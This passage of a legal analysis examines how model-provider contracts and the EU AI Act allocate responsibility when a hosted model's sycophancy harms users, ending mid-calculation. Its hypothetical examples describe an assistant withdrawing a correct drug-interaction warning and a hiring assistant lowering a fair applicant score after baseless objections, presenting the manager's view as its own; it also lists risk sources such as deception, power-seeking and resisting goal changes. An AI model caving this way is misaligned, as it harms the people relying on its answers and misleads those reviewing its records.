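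Leaving can also be expensive. Under the May 2025 agreement, a customer who has committed to a minimum spend owes the unpaid part immediately when the contract ends, unless the customer ended it "for cause". The agreement doesn't define that phrase, so a firm that left because of a harmful update might have to argue that it doesn't owe the money.

Anthropic's terms give customers no special right to leave after an update, but a customer may end the contract at any time. Anthropic may also end it, with 30 days' notice. That is very little time for a firm to replace a model it has tuned its prompts and checks to.

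### Who pays when someone sues

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a legal claim. The providers' indemnities cover intellectual property claims, such as a claim that a reply copies a protected text. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, extend the indemnity to output, but only for intellectual property claims. Google's indemnity for generated output has exclusions that also concern infringement, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. None of these indemnities covers a claim by a customer of the pharmacy who bleeds after following the assistant's advice.

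The firm, by contrast, may have to pay for claims against the provider. The May 2025 agreement requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's application, even if the customer has followed every rule. So if the injured man sued OpenAI, OpenAI could require the firm to pay.

Anthropic asks for less, at least on a narrow reading. Its customers must cover claims related to their use of Claude in breach of its policies, or related to "Inputs", which include what users type. The injured man's question was an input, so Anthropic could argue that the customer must cover his claim, although the clause may be meant for problems with the input itself, such as stolen data. Customers don't have to cover a claim to the extent that it arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law, an exception that OpenAI's version lacks.

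The limits on damages widen the difference. Suppose the firm pays $3,000 a month for the model. If OpenAI broke the contract, the firm could normally recover at most $36,000, a year's fees, and nothing for lost profits. But the limit doesn't apply to indemnities, so if the injured man won $500,000 from OpenAI, the firm could owe the full amount plus OpenAI's legal fees.

OpenAI's liability cap also does not apply if OpenAI was grossly negligent. A written defect report could therefore be useful even though OpenAI has no duty to act on it, because a provider that ignored clear evidence of dangerous answers would find it harder to argue that it was merely careless. Anthropic's cap has no stated exception for gross negligence, though it applies only as far as the law allows.

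### Extra rules for health, hiring and children

The providers' usage policies impose further duties on product makers, and the pharmacy assistant may be violating them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in a version that ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, requires a qualified person to review certain medical recommendations before they reach the individual. The reviewer must be able to change the recommendation and remains responsible for it. The individual must also be told that AI helped produce it.

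General information is exempt, so the assistant could explain how warfarin works without a pharmacist's review. But telling a particular customer that he can take ibuprofen with it looks like advice about his treatment, and a chatbot that answers such questions without review would probably fail the requirement. The firm could comply by sending these questions to a pharmacist, or perhaps by showing only general information.

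OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The policies don't define appropriate involvement, so it is unclear whether having a pharmacist approve the assistant's standard answers would be enough. OpenAI's service terms add that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

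Google's developer terms are stricter about health. In 2024, Google barred the use of its Gemini service in clinical practice. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, the 2026 terms ban clinical uses and uses regulated as medical devices. A shop's medication assistant might count as clinical, so the firm would need to settle that before choosing Gemini.

Anthropic also requires human review and disclosure when its model, Claude, screens or ranks job applicants, so a hiring tool cannot reject people based on the model's output alone. It allows children's products to use Claude if they follow extra guidelines. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, in a version from April 2025, bans children's products and any other service that under-18s are likely to use.

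These rules could prevent injuries, since a pharmacist who reads the answer first may notice that the warning is missing. They also help Anthropic, which can answer a complaint about the assistant's sycophancy by asking why no pharmacist reviewed the advice. The firm's breach would also put the claim clearly within the indemnity it gave Anthropic.

### The day after the pharmacy firm finds the defect

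If the firm finds that its assistant withdraws correct warnings when customers object, it can send the provider its test results. Anthropic invites reports of inaccurate or harmful output and gives an email address for them, but doesn't promise a reply. Both providers may use the firm's feedback without owing anything for it.

To get an answer, the firm would have to raise the report as a dispute. Anthropic must respond to a dispute notice in a timely manner and try in good faith to resolve the dispute. OpenAI must also attempt an informal resolution, and must attend a settlement conference if the firm asks for one. If talks fail, the firm can start arbitration, but it would still need to show that the provider had broken a promise. In arbitration with OpenAI, the firm would also pay the filing fees.

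The firm can't demand a repair, a return to an earlier version or an explanation of the cause. It also risks losing access to the model, because OpenAI may suspend a customer where necessary to stop use that creates a "credible risk of harm". A report that the assistant is giving dangerous advice about medicines could fit that description. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to keep such a suspension narrow and to restore access once the customer has resolved the problem, which the firm may be unable to do if the problem lies in the model's training.

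The May 2025 agreement also bars each side from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. A firm that publicly blamed OpenAI's model for a defect in its product might break this clause, although public criticism from an outside group led to FoloToy's suspension.

The contracts also restrict how the firm repairs its own product. One repair would be to download an open model and fine-tune it on good replies from the old assistant. OpenAI prohibits using its output to train a model intended as a substitute for its own, and since November its policy has explicitly included using its models to score or select the training examples. Anthropic requires permission to train on Claude's output. The firm would need to have pharmacists write the examples or find a model with looser terms.

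OpenAI's policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing" without explaining the phrase, but it separately allows model evaluation and benchmarking. A product maker should therefore be allowed to measure how often its own assistant abandons correct answers, particularly as OpenAI makes customers responsible for evaluating output.

For now, the firm has to rely on its own measures, such as fixed answers and calls to the pharmacist, or switch off the feature.

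### What larger customers can negotiate

OpenAI's agreement allows special terms in a customer's order form, which overrides the standard agreement where the two conflict. A signed order form also protects the customer from most later changes to the agreement and policies, but under the May 2025 version, this protection does not cover customers who order through an automated web page. Terms that a customer prints on its own purchase order have no effect.

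Government buyers have obtained some changes. In a 2024 agreement for US agencies, OpenAI agreed that material policy updates would not bind customers who hadn't accepted them, though using a new service counted as acceptance. Anthropic's usage policy lets it tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. These concessions change the rules the customer must follow but do not make the provider more responsible for how the model behaves.

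A buyer with enough bargaining power could ask for a promise about the model's behavior. The order form might name a dated version of the model and 500 questions it answers correctly, then require that it abandon no more than 13% of those answers when challenged. A model whose true rate was 10% would fail this test by chance only about 1% of the time, so a failure would be good evidence that something had changed. The buyer could also require a new test after every update, access to the old version while the provider investigates a failure, and a refund if the buyer has to end the contract.

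The provider would have reasons to refuse. It might have to keep an old model running for one customer, and a customer could write questions that no model handles well. The parties would also need a second test to check that the model accepts valid corrections, or the provider could pass the first by making the model resist all corrections.

The pharmacy firm is unlikely to get accuracy targets or repair deadlines from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it may have to give them to the pharmacy chain, because a large chain can insist on them when it buys from a small supplier. The firm would be safer promising only what it controls, such as how quickly it will switch to fixed answers after a defect report.

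### Who should carry the risk

Providers can reasonably defend these terms. One model may serve a medication assistant, a game and a tool for writing adverts, and the provider can't test it for every use. The product maker knows its customers and can decide not to launch. If the provider paid for every injury, product makers would also have less reason to test. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, similarly thinks users bear some responsibility for understanding that a chatbot is not their doctor or lawyer.

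This defence is strongest for mistakes that depend on one product's design. It is much weaker for sycophancy, which providers know about and can measure before release. It hardly works once a customer has reported the defect with evidence. Providers can also learn more about how customers use their models than the argument suggests. OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring, according to the change log in its usage policies. Anthropic can require customers to explain how they use its service.

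The other defence is that a price of $36,000 a year does not include insurance against million-dollar claims. If each customer had a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, covering those claims would cost an average of $10,000 per customer per year and raise each bill by 28%. Many firms might prefer to pay less and go without the cover.

The same calculation also supports the critics. A provider with 1,000 customers could plan for about ten claims a year, while a single claim could bankrupt a small firm. The provider would also have more reason to retrain the model if it paid part of the cost. A fairer contract might leave the product maker responsible for its own design and testing, but require the provider to respond to documented reports and share the cost of defects it has confirmed but not fixed. The standard terms do not include such an arrangement, and a small firm cannot negotiate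 one.

The law gives the firm limited protection. The EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms protects only consumers, so it doesn't cover a company buying access to a model. The EU Data Act protects businesses from unfair terms imposed by another business, but only on matters such as data access and use. German courts can strike down unfair standard terms between companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic both choose Irish law for European customers, so that protection may not apply. In California, whose law governs most other customers' contracts, a company can't use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or wilful injury, but supplying a model that gives in too easily would rarely count as either.

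The man who took ibuprofen never agreed to these terms, so the limits on damages between the two companies don't by themselves restrict his claim. For high-risk AI systems, Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the supplier and the product maker to agree in writing on the information and technical access the supplier must provide.

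## The EU AI Act's duties on the maker of a high-risk product

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on the company that sells a high-risk AI system, even if another company trained the model inside it. A product maker may therefore have to repair or withdraw a product because of a defect it didn't cause. Article 25 requires the product maker's suppliers to help it with information and access, and an amending law of July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, made that duty more specific. Neither version clearly requires the model provider to repair its model.

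Hiring software is a simpler example than the pharmacy assistant because the Act lists it by name. Suppose a small company builds an assistant on a hosted model and sells it to employers, who use it to score job applications. The assistant gives one applicant 82 out of 100, which is fair because she meets every requirement. A manager replies that the applicant doesn't seem right for the team. The assistant apologises and lowers her score to 61, below the employer's cut-off for interviews. This is sycophancy again, since the manager gave no new information.

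### Why the hiring assistant is high-risk, and who answers for it

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses that make a system high-risk. Employment is one, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk, but never a system that profiles people, and scoring an applicant's suitability is almost certainly profiling. The law firm Osborne Clarke says in its summary, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), that the exemption may also be narrower than many companies expect.

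Under the Act, the product maker is the "provider" of the hiring assistant because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The employer is the "deployer". The company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose AI model and has separate duties under Articles 53 to 55. For hiring tools, the product maker checks its own compliance before sale, without an outside certifier.

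### What the product maker must do about the score

Article 9 requires the product maker to look for foreseeable risks throughout the product's life and reduce them. Managers often disagree with scores, so the maker should test what happens when they do. Schnurr (2026) writes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, that the maker must also consider how the model it bought affects the product's risks.

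Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance. An assistant that scores the same application at 82 or 61 depending on the manager's mood does not perform consistently. But the Act sets no limit on how often an assistant may give in to the user this way, and the technical standards meant to supply such details are late, so the product maker has to choose a limit and be ready to defend it.

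An ordinary bias test could miss the worst effect of this defect. Suppose older and younger applicants are equally qualified, and the assistant lowers an applicant's score in response to 40% of baseless objections, regardless of age group. If a manager makes baseless objections to 10% of the younger applicants and 30% of the older ones, the assistant unfairly lowers the scores of 4% of the younger group and 12% of the older group. A test that used the same number of objections for each group would find no difference between them.

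The manager can still disagree, since Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it. But the assistant presents the manager's opinion as its own assessment, so anyone who reads the file later sees a low score and no sign of an override. The product maker could fix this without the model provider by keeping the first score unchanged, recording the manager's decision beside it, and providing a separate way to submit missing facts and request a new score.

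Under Article 20, if a product maker has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and tell the employers using it. The duty doesn't depend on who caused the problem. If a model update doubles the caving rate overnight, the product maker has to act, even if the model provider refuses to help. The maker could fix the scores in its own software, return to an older version of the model or switch supplier. If none of those works, it has to take the product out of use.

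If the defect also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the product maker must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. Unequal treatment of older applicants could meet that test. The investigation may be difficult with a hosted model, because the product maker can't inspect the model's training.

### What the employer must do

Article 26 sets out the employer's duties in using the tool. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them in full. The employer must follow the product maker's instructions, monitor the tool and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. It must also tell applicants that it is using the tool.

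The manager's objections cause the defect, so the employer would do better to have someone else review every score that changed after an objection, even though the manager is the obvious person to oversee the assistant. The employer must keep the assistant's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, so a reviewer could use them to compare first and final scores.

If the employer has reason to think the assistant threatens applicants' rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the assistant and inform the product maker and the authorities. Article 26 does not require the employer to repair the product.

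### When the pharmacy assistant is high-risk

The pharmacy assistant isn't on the Annex III list. It would still be high-risk under Article 6(1) if it were a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needed an independent assessment before sale. That depends largely on the purpose its maker gives it, including in advertising. If the pharmacy firm promises to tell customers whether their own medicines are safe together, EU medical device law probably applies, and software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an outside assessment. An assistant that only finds and displays passages from official leaflets is more likely to fall outside that law.

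Under the 2026 amendment, printed in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health. To be high-risk, the assistant must also be part of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment. The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which of the Act's duties it will limit for products such as medical devices, where other EU law already protects people equally well. Those limits could extend to Article 25.

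If the assistant isn't high-risk, its maker has far fewer duties under the Act. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system (European Commission, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, 2026). Consumer and product safety law still applies. According to Schnurr, the maker of any AI system must also inform the authorities if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

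But the AI Act would not require the pharmacy firm to run a risk management process, reach an appropriate level of accuracy or sign an agreement with its model supplier. The Act could therefore regulate an assistant that makes someone miss out on an interview more strictly than one that causes bleeding.

### How another company becomes the provider

Article 25 moves the product maker's duties to another company in three situations:

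- The other company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market. A recruitment agency might sell the hiring assistant under its own brand, for example. The two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. An employer might fine-tune the hiring assistant on its own past decisions. This counts if the product maker's original assessment did not plan for the change, and the change affects compliance or the system's purpose.
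- It gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An employer might instruct a general chatbot to rank applicants.

A company can easily change a system's purpose by accident. A human resources department could take on the full set of duties, including risk management and technical documentation, by writing a prompt. Schnurr also thinks that using a general-purpose system in a high-risk field would probably count as changing its purpose.

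Updates to a hosted model are harder to classify, and the Act doesn't settle who is responsible for their effects. Suppose the model provider changes the model behind the hiring assistant, and the assistant starts giving in to managers far more often. The change affects compliance, and the product maker may not have planned for it. A literal reading of the rule on substantial modification could then make the model provider responsible for the whole hiring product. Legislators seem unlikely to have intended that, particularly if the product maker chose a model name knowing that the model behind it could change without notice.

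### What the 2026 amendment changed

When one of these situations occurs, the original provider is no longer responsible for that system, but paragraph 2 requires it to cooperate with the company that takes over. Paragraph 4 covers the relationship between the maker of a high-risk product and the companies that supply its parts. The 2026 regulation changed both paragraphs.

In the redline below, struck-through words appear only in the original, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*. Bold words are new and come from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*.

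| Provision | Old and new wording |
|---|---|
| Paragraph 2, aim of the cooperation | "in particular ~~regarding the~~ **with regard to** compliance with the conformity assessment" |
| Paragraph 2, documents | **"technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance"** |
| Paragraph 2, defects | **"informing the new providers about known limitations and failure modes"** |
| Paragraph 2, access | **"targeted technical access, including for testing and validation"** |
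| Paragraph 2, opt-out | "the obligation to **cooperate with the new providers and** hand over the documentation" |
| Paragraph 4, what the supplier provides | "an AI system, **AI model,** tools, services, components, or processes" |

The first change is stylistic. The next three matter more, because the old text required "necessary information" and "reasonably expected technical access" without giving examples. A company that takes over a system can now cite the original provider's duty to disclose known failures. That provider can still dispute what it must disclose, because the list applies only "where relevant".

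The opt-out became clearer at the same time. Paragraph 2 doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The old version of the opt-out mentioned only documentation, so one could argue that the provider still had to cooperate in other ways. The new version covers both documentation and cooperation. A chatbot company can therefore avoid all the duties listed in paragraph 2 by clearly ruling out such a change in its terms.

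The words "AI model" in paragraph 4 mainly clarify that an existing duty covers models. The old text didn't name models among the things a supplier might provide, but its exception for open-source suppliers excluded general-purpose AI models. That exclusion made sense only if the paragraph already covered them.

The regulation also made it possible to fine companies that breach either paragraph. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, it is the lower of the two, so a product maker with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. Since paragraph 4 requires an agreement between the product maker and its supplier, both could be fined for not having one.

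### Which paragraph covers the hiring assistant

An employer that turns a finished chatbot into a hiring tool can use paragraph 2 and its new list. The small company that built the hiring assistant usually can't. It didn't change the purpose of someone else's product. It bought access to a model and built a new system around it, so it has to rely on paragraph 4. (The line isn't always sharp, because a hosted service with its own filters and tools may itself be an AI system.)

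Paragraph 4 requires the product maker and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. It does not list specifics such as failure modes or testing access, and leaves those to the two companies. It also has no opt-out for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use.

Paragraph 4 also covers open models if they are general-purpose. But the standard licence for GPT-OSS-120B doesn't look like the agreement the Act describes. OpenAI may not know which product makers have downloaded the model, and it is unclear how either side would comply.

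### Whether the model provider must disclose a caving rate

Suppose the model provider finds in testing that its model abandons 12% of correct answers when users object. Unless the provider had opted out, an employer that had turned the provider's chatbot into a hiring tool would have a good claim under paragraph 2 to learn of this, because the tendency is a known failure mode.

The employer's claim to the exact figure is weaker. The provider could write that the chatbot sometimes changes correct answers under pressure, and argue that this was enough. The employer could respond that the documentation must be sufficient for assessing accuracy, and that nobody can do that from such a vague warning. If the provider had never measured the rate, it would have no figure to disclose. Access for testing partly makes up for this, because the employer could measure the rate itself.

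The hiring company's position under paragraph 4 is less certain. For Article 15, Schnurr suggests that suppliers might share a model's average performance, how it varies between uses, what makes it worse and how they tested it. These categories would cover a caving rate, but he offers them as proposals for discussion.

His own limits on requests would also give the model provider a reason to refuse. A supplier would have to provide only what the product maker needs for a specific duty under the Act, including at least whatever the product maker can't reasonably find out for itself. The hiring company can measure caving by challenging the assistant on a few hundred sample applications, and the result would be more informative than a general figure from the model provider.

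The model provider should find it harder to withhold facts that the hiring company can't discover. For example, it may know that the next version will give in more often, or that a certain kind of objection causes trouble. The most defensible reading is that the provider must disclose a serious weakness it knows about, but not necessarily its measurements of that weakness. An agreement could remove the doubt by naming the test and requiring the provider to share the result for each new version.

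The model provider might also claim that the figure is a trade secret. Paragraph 5 protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4, though Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, extends similar protection to suppliers. A confidentiality agreement would be a better response to this concern than withholding the figure, since product makers can already learn roughly the same thing by testing the model.

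### Whether anyone must repair the model

Article 25 doesn't expressly require a supplier to repair anything. The product maker could argue that "other assistance" includes a repair, because the assistance must enable it to comply fully with the Act. That argument would have some force if the defect came from training and no measure around the model could contain it. But the article requires an agreement about assistance, and the model provider could reply that the product maker can comply by choosing another model.

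Schnurr suggests that suppliers distribute updates and patches when they become available, and share corrective measures once they have identified a serious incident connected to their product. Neither proposal would oblige a model provider to create a patch.

The hiring company therefore has the clearest duty to act, but only the model provider can retrain the hosted model. The Act can still lead to a repair, because the hiring company can correct the scores in its own software. It is less effective against a defect that appears throughout an open-ended conversation, because there is no single number to correct. Every product maker using the model would then have to build its own defence against the same defect.

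### CERRE's proposal to limit the suppliers' duty

The maker of a high-risk product often can't see all of the product's suppliers. The hiring company might buy a ready-made assistant from one business, which runs it on a second business's cloud service using a third's model. Schnurr compares having each supplier send information directly to the hiring company with having it pass along the chain, where each business collects what it needs from the one before it.

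The wording of paragraph 4 favours direct exchange, because it mentions only an agreement between the product maker and the supplier. Schnurr prefers exchange along the chain. A company can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, and the provider of a search engine that an assistant briefly consults doesn't know that the search is helping to choose an employee. The chain also needs fewer new contracts because it uses existing ones. He acknowledges, however, that paragraph 4 mostly doesn't specify what suppliers further up the chain owe each other.

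He would also require product makers to link each request to a specific duty. Without this limit, he argues, a supplier with many customers could receive so many speculative requests that it would be slow to answer the useful ones. The more a component affects the product's risks, the more its supplier should have to disclose. The model in a hiring assistant probably affects that product's risks a great deal.

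His most contentious proposal would apply paragraph 4 only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the product maker covering the high-risk system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk use in their terms, as they can under paragraph 2. That exclusion would fail if a supplier with such a contract knew about the use and accepted it, for instance by marketing its model for hiring. Anthropic's usage policy sets conditions for hiring tools, so Anthropic would struggle to argue that it never expected them.

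CERRE's members include companies with a stake in the outcome. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared. According to the paper, they bear no responsibility for its contents, and CERRE's rules protect academic independence. Microsoft's interest is complicated because it resells OpenAI's models, so it would often be the direct supplier and would have to obtain information from OpenAI on its customers' behalf.

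The Act's wording is one reason to reject limiting paragraph 4 to third parties with a direct contract. The paragraph covers third parties whose models "are used or integrated in a high-risk AI system" and doesn't mention a direct contract. When legislators amended it in 2026 to add models, they didn't add that condition, and they kept the opt-out in paragraph 2.

The limit could also let model providers avoid the duty by selling through intermediaries. Even a direct customer might not benefit from the duty, because a company that accepts standard terms online may never tell the model provider what it is building. The model provider could then argue that the contract did not concern a high-risk system. Teichmann's criteria of control and capability also weigh against the limit, since the model provider controls training however it sells the model.

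Schnurr concedes that unequal bargaining power may prevent fair contracts, and that voluntary cooperation may fail when an incident makes it most necessary. He suggests backing them up with guidance and, in some cases, other mechanisms.

A narrower limit would solve most of the problem he identifies. It could exempt search engines and other services that a system uses only in passing, but keep the duty for foundation models. The hiring company nearly always knows which model it uses, and there are few enough model providers for them to publish standard information about known failures and updates.

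### When the duties begin, and the missing guidance

Article 25 and the other high-risk duties will apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Until then, the hiring company can't use Article 25 to demand anything from its model provider. The duties will apply to medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2028.

Products already on sale when the rules begin get a further exemption until their design changes significantly. If even one copy is sold before the rules begin, later copies of the same product are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

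This could discourage repairs. If the hiring company launches in November 2027 and doesn't change its design, it may escape the high-risk duties. If it later replaces the model with one that gives in less often, a regulator might treat that as a significant change and apply all of them. The exemption may not last long for a product built on a hosted model, because the provider will eventually retire the model and the company will have to replace it. But it's unclear whether replacing the model counts as a significant change of design.

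The Commission has promised guidelines that could answer some of these questions. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, was still developing guidance on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which was online in late July, listed both among the planned guidelines.

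The Commission had made more progress on other guidance. On 19 May it released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and it took comments until 23 July (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). It published its transparency guidelines on 20 July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

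Article 25 also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to write template contract terms for product makers and their suppliers. In June, Schnurr was still recommending what those terms should contain. They could help a small company ask for notice of updates, a list of known failures and a named contact for urgent questions. But the terms would be voluntary, so a large model provider could decline to use them.

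## The EU AI Act's duties on the model provider

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required every model provider to describe its model to the companies that build on it. Unlike Article 25, it also covers products that aren't high-risk, so both the pharmacy firm and the hiring company can rely on it. Article 55 also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce certain large-scale risks. Neither article clearly requires a provider to measure or repair a model's tendency to give in to users.

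### What product makers are entitled to know

The documentation must give product makers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. It must also contain at least the following items, which the European Commission's *Annex XII* lists:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of AI system it can be part of
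- the acceptable use policies
- the release date and methods of distribution
- how the model interacts with outside hardware or software
- the versions of any relevant software
- the model's architecture and number of weights
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the licence
- the instructions, tools and infrastructure needed to build the model into a product
- the type and origin of the data used for training and testing, and how the provider curated it

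None of these items covers the model's behavior, test results or weaknesses. A provider could complete the whole list without mentioning that its model abandons correct answers when users object.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to document models they released in the EU before August 2025. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4o from its API before then, so it may never have to document that model.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish information about using the model, which should include its limitations, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A firm that downloads a model should therefore check the model's public description for warnings about sycophancy.

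### Whether a tendency to cave is a "limitation"

A model provider could argue that Article 53 doesn't require it to disclose caving. Annex XII omits test results, but Article 53 expressly includes them in the technical file that providers keep for the AI Office. If legislators had wanted product makers to see test results, they could have included them in Annex XII too. The provider could add that caving isn't a limit on what the model can do, since the model gave the right answer at first.

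Product makers have a good reply based on the article's wording. The documentation must provide a good understanding of the model's limitations and contain at least the Annex XII items. If completing the list were always enough, the requirement about limitations would add nothing. A company building a medication assistant would ordinarily consider it a limitation if the model couldn't be relied on to keep a correct warning.

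On the better reading, a provider that knows its model often caves must warn product makers. The case for having to disclose exactly how often it caves is weaker, as it is under Article 25.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* doesn't settle whether model providers must tell product makers about known weaknesses. Its summary of what product makers receive follows Annex XII closely and leaves out test results. The Commission could settle the question by adding known weaknesses to the annex, which Article 53 lets it amend as technology develops.

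### The Code of Practice and its documentation form

Providers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers of advanced models have signed it. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, include a form that providers can use to document a model. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks which entries product makers receive and which only the authorities can request:

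| Subject | Product makers receive | Only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A range, such as 5 to 15 billion weights | The exact number |
| Use | Intended or restricted uses, and suitable or unsuitable kinds of product | Nothing further |
| Data | Type, origin and curation | How the provider obtained and selected the data, and its checks for bias |
| Training process | Nothing | The methods, the reasons for key choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for" |

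The form has no entry for behavioral weaknesses. Product makers also do not receive its description of post-training, the main source of sycophancy. If a provider began rewarding thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did in April 2025, the pharmacy firm would learn little from the form except, perhaps, that the box for "user data" was ticked. A national authority investigating the hiring assistant could obtain the description of training through the AI Office, even though the hiring company could not.

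The Code's commitment to answer questions is more useful. Signatories must publish a contact for product makers. If a product maker needs more information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, the signatory must normally provide it within 14 days. The pharmacy firm could ask whether the provider has tested how its model responds to baseless objections, and what it found. The providers' standard contracts set no deadline for answering such a question.

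The provider could still refuse to disclose trade secrets, or tell the firm to run the test itself. The wording could also be read more narrowly, to cover only information that is necessary both for understanding the model and for complying with the Act. Under that reading, the pharmacy firm might not be entitled to the information, because it has few duties under the Act if its assistant isn't high-risk. But that reading fits poorly with Article 53, which covers all product makers.

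### Whether sycophancy is a systemic risk

Article 55 applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, and the Commission can add other models.

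Product makers would benefit greatly if these duties covered sycophancy. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out a process in which providers test for each systemic risk before release and hold the model back if the risk is unacceptable. A provider must repeat the assessment before releasing any change of its own that seriously undermines its earlier conclusion that the risks were acceptable. A similar rule for sycophancy might have stopped the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

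The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; humans losing control of a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only the last resembles sycophancy. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large numbers of people or at those who make important decisions. The pharmacy customer already held his false belief, and the assistant gave in to it without any strategy. A model that flattered millions of voters into adopting a political view would come much closer to the definition.

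Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. To help them, the Code lists ten model tendencies that could be sources of such risks:

- acting against human intent
- acting against human values
- using its abilities harmfully, for instance to deceive
- making things up or spreading misinformation
- discriminatory bias
- unreliable performance
- disregard for the law
- seeking power or resisting changes to its goals
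- colluding with other AI systems
- failing to coordinate with them, or coming into conflict

Sycophancy isn't on the list, but an assistant that withdraws a correct warning is unreliable and spreads misinformation. That doesn't by itself make sycophancy a systemic risk, because the Code treats these tendencies only as possible sources of such risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products built on a model.

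Sycophancy in a popular model could have a large impact and spread widely. But it isn't specific to advanced capabilities, since small models also give in to users, and in many experiments they do so more than advanced ones.

Ordinary sycophancy in a specialist product is almost certainly outside the Code's definition of systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues do include public mental health among the risks to consider, and they recognise that some risks grow with a model's reach. This is a reasonable argument for assessing a chatbot that flatters hundreds of millions of people, particularly if its ability to hold convincing, personal conversations makes the flattery more harmful. The argument does not apply well to a pharmacy assistant that drops a warning.

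The Code's monitoring duty is also limited. Signatories must monitor how their models behave in their own products after release, but the Code doesn't expressly require them to monitor each customer's product. It suggests collecting user feedback and offering ways to report problems.

### When an injury becomes a serious incident

The duty to report serious incidents is broader. The European Commission interprets it as covering any malfunction of a model with systemic risk that directly or indirectly leads to serious harm of the kinds listed in the Act. Signatories to the Code must report a death within 10 days of learning that their model was involved, and serious harm to someone's health within 15 days. If the pharmacy customer needs hospital treatment for bleeding, the model provider may have to report it to the AI Office. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also count,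 which could include the hiring assistant's unfair treatment of older applicants.

The Commission's guidelines refer to "any incident or malfunctioning", and under the Commission's reading the scale of the harm doesn't matter. That reading counts against a provider who objects that the Code tells signatories to interpret every commitment in light of systemic risk, and that one customer's bleeding isn't systemic.

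The first report must describe the chain of events and anything the provider has done or plans to do about them. The provider must update it at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and the final report must analyse the root cause. The pharmacy firm would like to see that analysis, but the Code requires the provider to send it to the authorities. The provider can treat the incident as resolved once it has taken measures to remedy the harm, where possible, and dealt with any related systemic risk. This may not require retraining the model.

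### When fine-tuning makes a product maker a model provider

A product maker that changes a model enough becomes a model provider itself. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission uses a rough test: the change must take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Suppose the pharmacy firm downloads a model with 8 billion weights that its provider trained on 15 trillion tokens. The firm fine-tunes it on 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, or 15 million tokens in all.

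| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
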